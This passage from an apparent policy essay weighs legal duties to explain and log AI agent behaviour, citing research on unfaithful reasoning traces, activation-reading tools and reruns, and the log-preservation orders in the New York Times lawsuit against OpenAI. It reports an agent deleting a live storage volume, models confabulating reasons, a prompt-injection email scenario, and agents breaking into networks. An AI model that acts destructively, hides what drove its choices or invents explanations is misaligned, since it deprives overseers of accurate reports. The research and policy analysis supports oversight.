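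These articles, like the Act's logging rule, would not have covered the PocketOS agent. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not fill the gap, because it mentions monitoring reasoning traces only as an example.

### Four kinds of evidence about an agent's reasons

If a law did require an explanation of the PocketOS deletion, the developer could offer four kinds of evidence.

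| Evidence | What it might reveal | Main weakness | What someone must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reasoning trace | What the agent wrote before it sent the command, such as a belief that the volume held only test data | May leave out what drove the choice | The full trace |
| Readings of the model's internal activity | Concepts active in the model that the trace does not mention | A fluent description can be false | The model version and the session |
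| Reruns with one input changed | Whether the agent would still delete the volume if its label or instructions were different | Needs many runs and a safe copy of the environment | The model version, session, instructions and tools |
| The model's account afterwards | A reason in plain language | The model may invent it | The session |

A reasoning trace written before the deletion is better evidence than a later confession, but it can still be incomplete. The same was true of the reasons that British police used to log.

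### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers usually test traces by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in experiments Anthropic published in 2025 using six kinds of hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in only 25% of cases the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is not a sign of completeness.

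Young then ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

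The higher figures are encouraging and show that 25% is not a fixed limit, but they also mean that a regulator could not assume one model's result holds for the next. Setting a minimum would also be difficult. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a developer near the threshold could pass or fail depending on who did the scoring.

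A simpler keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Much of the evidence would therefore be lost if a law required developers to keep only what the user saw. Research also suggests that training pressure on traces can make them less informative.

The hint tests have two limitations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work arguing that a missing hint may mean the model had too little room to write everything down, rather than that the trace misrepresents its reasoning. The difference matters to a regulator assigning blame, but in either case an investigator would not learn the cause from the trace. The tests are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoided planted hints and looked for inconsistencies in ordinary use, such as a model giving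 the same answer to contradictory questions and changing its argument to fit. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

Even a trace that mentions everything may not show what mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped models at each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems, let them continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often they reached the original answer. The importance of a step is

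*A = Q − V*

where *V* is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and *Q* the chance after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the final answer. The second, which led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not have told from the wording which remark was important.

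AI systems that read the traces also could not reliably identify the important steps. They did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable, and training helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. On easier problems, many traces contained no important step, because the model was likely to reach the same answer whatever it wrote.

These were small models working on mathematics, so the numbers do not apply to a frontier agent. Du and colleagues also cite earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to succeed, as an agent often does on a long task. That may be why the traces from the Hugging Face attack were so useful. METR could also compare them with the messages the agents sent one another. Investigators should treat a trace like a witness statement, which is valuable but needs checking against other evidence.

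### Reading a model's internal activity

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers mapped the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and saw it make up plausible reasoning to support an answer it already had. This is the best argument for tools that look inside a model, because reading the stated reasoning would not have revealed that it was made up.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder, a tool that researchers introduced in 2026, translates them into English. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

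*similarity(R(D(h)), h)*

as large as possible, where *h* is the activation, *D* writes the description and *R* does the rebuilding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the share of the activation that survives this process at about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

But the formula rewards descriptions that help the rebuilder, whether or not they are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the tool's creators have said that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful.

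*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much this matters. In 40 conversations, the researchers compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. They then compared it with fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified. The true account won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. So an investigator could be confident that a description belonged to the moment before the PocketOS deletion without knowing whether the sentence about live data was true.

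The tools are improving quickly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made versions that use more of the model's activity, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false statements. They tested the tools on tasks an investigator would care about, including detecting whether a hint had misled a model and catching a fabrication the model had not mentioned. However, they found that training the tools for longer could make them worse at some of these tasks.

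### Rerunning the case

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test explanations by checking what they predict. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B was describing a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the setting names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they renamed the settings "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 attempts.

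Other cases look more like the failures of an AI agent. In one, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. An operator could fix this by changing one line. An investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1 to $2 in computing.

The method tests how different inputs would have changed the result, which is almost what the CJEU suggested explaining for credit scores. The main difference is that a scoring formula gives the same answer each time, while a language model may not, so an investigator has to compare rates. With 30 attempts for each version of the input, a fall from 15 mistakes to 12 could easily be chance, while a fall from 26 to one is clearly a real effect.

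Rare accidents are harder to investigate by rerunning the task. If the PocketOS agent would delete the volume in only one session in 1,000, an investigator who repeated the whole task 30 times would see no deletion 97% of the time. Restarting the agent from a late point in the recorded session, as Du and colleagues did with mathematics problems, would work better. The investigator could restore the session to the moment after the agent found the token, label the storage volume "live customer data" in some runs, and compare how often the agent deleted it with and without the label. This kind of explanation depends on an audit log that records the complete session. It also requires the same version of the model and a copy of the tools that cannot affect real systems or data.

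Reruns also have limits that more computing would not remove. They can show which input mattered, but not the process inside the model that made it matter. Some possible causes also cannot be cleanly removed for a rerun. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, which an investigator cannot remove by editing a sentence.

The same researchers used their reruns to check the other kinds of explanation. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to any of three tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder, did not improve its answers. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant input and the behaviour, but it included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Such tools had worked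 well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. A hidden secret stands out because the concept is absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already there.

The models' own accounts were not much better. Karvonen and colleagues successfully trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of its own reasons. When they trained models to explain themselves freely, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with claims that were often wrong, though confident and specific like those in the PocketOS confession.

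### A state-of-the-art duty without a reliable method

When the EU adopted Article 25 of the GDPR, engineers already had encryption and access controls that could count as "state of the art". No available tool reliably explains why a frontier model acted as it did, so a law that held explanations to the same "state of the art" standard would at first require very little.

The CJEU took a stricter approach to credit scores when it refused to accept complexity as an excuse. That is fair to a credit agency, which can always recalculate a score. Applied to frontier agents, the same approach would force developers to withdraw their products from every task the law covered, a result that Selbst and Powles accepted. This may be right for some tasks. Evans and colleagues describe a medical system that rated asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk because hospitals had sent such patients straight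 to intensive care, where fewer of them died. Researchers noticed the error only because the system used readable rules. But legislators who want to forbid opaque models for certain decisions should do so openly, instead of requiring an explanation that nobody can give.

A more workable reading would require developers to use the best available methods and disclose how often those methods fail. At the end of 2026, that would mean three things an inspector can check: storing complete traces, keeping old model versions available, and being able to restart a recorded session.

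The reruns also provide a test that an explanation can fail, which assessments of explanation tools have lacked. If a developer claims that the PocketOS agent deleted the volume because it believed the volume held only test data, then clearly labeling the volume as holding more than test data should prevent most of the deletions. If it does not, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

### Would a mandate produce better explanations?

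Supporters of a mandate can reply that the tools are poor because nobody has had to build good ones. If the duty were tied to the state of the art, any company that improved on it would benefit, since regulators could then hold competitors to the higher standard. Such a duty could encourage many lines of research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists, among others, attempts to train models so that their reasoning traces play a larger part in producing the answer.

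Privacy law gives this argument only modest support. Bygrave doubted that Article 25 would create a market for privacy technology, even though much of that technology already existed. The recent work on natural language autoencoders was done without any legal duty to explain frontier models, so it is unclear how much a mandate would add.

A mandate would also create demand for explanations that satisfy inspectors, which language models can already produce easily. The city of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account of "equal weighting", although it did not fit the decision it was meant to explain. A court-appointed expert could compare that account with a formula, but a regulator that read a frontier model's explanation without rerunning the case would have nothing to compare it with.

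A false explanation can do more harm than a missing one. Investigators who know they cannot explain the PocketOS deletion have a reason to keep looking for the cause. If they instead accept that the agent simply guessed wrong about the test environment, they may add an instruction not to guess and overlook a fault in the model.

The risk is serious enough that a law should not yet require developers to state why a model acted. It could require them to preserve what an investigator would need to find out why, and to let a regulator or an independent evaluator run the experiments. Developers could still offer explanations, but would have to publish how well the method used to produce them had predicted the results of reruns. The duty could expand to include explanations as methods pass that test, and companies would gain more from research into making explanations accurate than from making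 them better written.

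## ChatGPT records in the New York Times lawsuit: logging against data minimisation

A developer that keeps complete sessions so investigators can rerun them also keeps whatever users typed, whereas Privacy by Design favours collecting little data and deleting it early. These aims conflicted in a 2025 copyright lawsuit in New York, when a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

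### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar claims. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. ChatGPT's stored conversations, or output logs, could show how often this happens. But when a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days.

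In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what law prevented this. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws around the world, but did not say whether it would set the chats aside. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

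OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little, and that the publishers were overriding users' privacy on the basis of speculation. Wang replied in her *Order* of 16 May that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, for example, might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If such people delete more chats than others do, the remaining chats will understate the copying, however many there are. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

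According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. The order stopped OpenAI from deleting records but did not require it to create any. A logging mandate would require companies to create records, so legislators would have to decide whether zero-retention agreements could continue. If they exempted these agreements, the developer would have no record of any agent that a business customer built under one.

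The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), agreed by both sides, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The document doesn't explain the exception, but European privacy law is the most likely reason. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

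### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, which they accepted as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

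OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretapping case because users had shared their chats with OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business.

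The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, so it does not contain the deleted conversations kept under the preservation order. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving those conversations to anyone. The court ordered a test of whether the deletions had destroyed evidence, but the result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' account. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the preservation order contributed to the case, although they can see the burden it placed on ChatGPT's users.

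In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They also say that OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not search its logs, although it had the tools to do so and, by June 2023, a de-identified set of 78 million conversations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

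These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order to produce the sample and calls the publishers' demands an invasion of its users' privacy. But Wang had said in February that whether OpenAI had obeyed her preservation order was an "ongoing issue".

The missing chats still matter to the outcome. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in October that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers object that deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million chats in the sample. Even if the replaced chats had contained verbatim outputs at 100 times the measured rate, they would have added only about 120 cases. The greater uncertainty is about the deleted and temporary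 chats that the sample never included. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the court had yet to rule on summary judgment, which could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

### A ceiling and a floor

Wang had to improvise because no statute specified which chats OpenAI should keep, for how long, or what should happen when a user deleted one. A logging law that didn't settle these points would leave European companies in a similar position. By default, Article 25(2) of the GDPR allows a controller to keep personal data only as long as each purpose requires, while a rule like the AI Act's six-month minimum sets the shortest time that logs must be kept.

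A company can obey both the AI Act's six-month minimum and the GDPR's limit on storage if its purpose really requires keeping the data that long, and the AI Act may itself supply that purpose. But the AI Act's minimum gives way where data protection law provides otherwise. This can make the rules circular for a company deciding how long to keep a particular field, because the AI Act defers to the GDPR, under which the answer depends on a purpose that may come from the AI Act. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that EU or national law obliges a company to keep. A law that named the fields would make it clear when the exception applied, while a general duty to keep "logs" would leave this unclear.

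Logs can also protect privacy, as the Finnish nurse's case showed. But a hospital's access log only needs to record who opened which file and when, not the diagnosis. Investigating an AI agent may require logging the contents as well.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in her mailbox and forward it to her accountant. The agent opens 12 emails and forwards the wrong one, a clinic's bill that names her treatment.

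| Field in the log | What it tells an investigator | Why privacy law would want it removed or limited |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's instruction | Whether the agent went beyond its task | It may mention private matters |
| Time, tool and approval for each step | The order of events and who allowed them | It shows when and how she works |
| Search terms | Whether the agent looked more widely than necessary | They may reveal an illness or a dispute |
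| Sender and subject of each opened email | What the agent saw | They identify people who never used the agent |
| Text and attachments | Whether something in an email misled the agent | The log becomes a second copy of the mailbox |
| Recipient of the forwarded email | Who now has the bill | It identifies another outsider |
| Reasoning trace | Why the agent may have chosen the bill | It probably quotes the emails |

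The log must also link these steps. Tallam points out that an agent can leak data through a sequence of actions that are each permitted. Here the owner had allowed the agent to read and send email, so neither log entry would look wrong by itself.

The text of the emails is the hardest field to decide on. One of the 12 might have contained an attacker's hidden instructions to forward medical bills, and without the text an investigator could not distinguish that attack from a mistake. But if the log keeps the text after the owner deletes the clinic's email, she has the same complaint as the ChatGPT users whose deleted chats OpenAI had to retain.

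### Ruohonen's case against "by design" principles

Ruohonen (2025) argues in *"By design" principles considered harmful* that such conflicts are common because legislators have adopted one "by design" principle after another without comparing them. For instance, the EU promotes data that are "open by design" and also requires products that are "secure by default". Finland followed the first principle in openly distributing geolocation data, but later regretted it because the data allegedly revealed sensitive details of critical infrastructure. The EU's Data Act promotes people's access to the data their products generate, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to minimise those data. Extreme minimisation would leave people with little useful data to access.

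Ruohonen wants legislators to look for these contradictions while they draft a law and assess its likely effects. They should ask where the matter belongs between two extremes, such as fully open and fully closed. If it belongs somewhere in the middle, they should write exemptions or clarifications into the law.

His complaint that these principles are mostly slogans is too harsh on Article 25, which has led to large fines and some specific orders. Several of the contradictions he describes appear only at the extremes, and most real systems are neither fully open nor fully closed. But his advice is right for AI logs, where even a moderate rule creates the conflict, because the law has to determine whether the clinic's bill goes into the log. Cavoukian's principles do not settle this, because independent verification is a reason to keep logs, while protecting data throughout its life is a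 reason to delete them. Cavoukian also held that privacy can be protected without sacrificing other aims, but whether this is true of logs depends on how engineers design them.

### What the compromises cost an investigator

The mildest compromise replaces names and addresses with codes and stores the key separately. If the same address always gets the same code, an investigator can see that the agent sent the clinic's bill to someone other than the accountant without learning who received it. Someone must then use the key to identify the recipient and ask them to delete the bill.

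This works well for fixed fields but badly for free text, as OpenAI's production of the 20 million chats showed. OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, about 1,000 per chat. The company called these "intentionally robust", while Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, five weeks after the first and a week before evidence gathering ended. The News Plaintiffs said even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. Lighter redaction would have helped the plaintiffs but increased the risk of a reader recognising someone from what they had written.

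A developer could also set separate retention periods, for example keeping the times, tools, codes and approvals for two years but deleting the emails and reasoning traces after six months. Investigators would then lose the contents of any case discovered after six months. Anthropic found one of Claude's break-ins in a transcript that was about seven months old, so under this rule it would have had only the records kept for two years. A law could suspend deletion for the affected sessions once someone reports an incident, much as OpenAI continued to preserve chats from the 89 domains, but this would help only with incidents that someone already suspects.

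Developers could also keep the full contents in sealed storage and open it only on grounds stated in the law, such as a serious incident or a court order. OpenAI similarly stored the chats it preserved in a separate system, barred their use for anything except legal obligations, and limited access to a small, audited legal and security team. Restricting access this way protects users from casual browsing, but it also prevents broad searches for unknown incidents. Anthropic had no specific suspicion about most of the 481 million transcripts it scanned, so a strict rule might have forbidden the scan.

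The law could allow automated searches of the sealed store that release only the matches. An investigator would then depend on whoever wrote the search, which the publishers wanted to avoid when they opposed OpenAI's offer to search on their behalf. A regulator would therefore need the right to run its own searches. It would also need the logs to be searchable, since the publishers allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them.

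The most privacy-friendly design does not store the text. Beshane built a prototype that records a mathematical fingerprint of each request, along with selected details, instead of the request itself. If the shop owner still has the clinic's email, an investigator can compute its fingerprint and check it against the log. The system signs the fingerprints in batches, and a batch of 100,000 takes about a tenth of a second. It also gives the user a signed receipt, which she can use to challenge the company to produce the matching record. If a developer deletes the underlying text, the signed records can still be verified.

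But nobody can turn a fingerprint back into an email. If the owner and the clinic have both deleted the message, the investigator can prove that a record existed but cannot read it. Short or predictable entries are also easy to guess from their fingerprints. Someone with a list of likely email addresses could compute each one's fingerprint and check whether it appears in the log. Mixing in a secret value prevents this, but the investigator then needs the secret too. Beshane adds that a signature does not prove that a model ran as the record describes, and that a dishonest operator could leave out records before signing a batch or show different versions to different people. An outside witness that compares the versions would make showing different ones much harder.

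### The danger of keeping all the logs in one place

Every compromise that retains the text of chats creates something worth stealing. If a service that normally deletes chats after 30 days has to keep them for six months, it will hold about six times as many at any moment for a thief to take. The people whose chats are stored can do little to protect themselves. Chatbot logs could contain material as intimate as Vastaamo's therapy records.

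People authorised to read stored chats are also a risk. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI had misled them about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their allegation that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. AI agents could also reach stored chats that are badly isolated. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal network.

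It would be safer for each developer to keep the text of its logs, encrypted and out of its agents' reach, and send the regulator only the fingerprints. If the regulator instead held copies of all developers' logs to prevent tampering, one intruder could read the private conversations of several companies' customers. The fingerprints would let the regulator detect any later change without holding anyone's email. The regulator could not recover text that a developer had lost or destroyed, so this design would also need heavy penalties for missing records.
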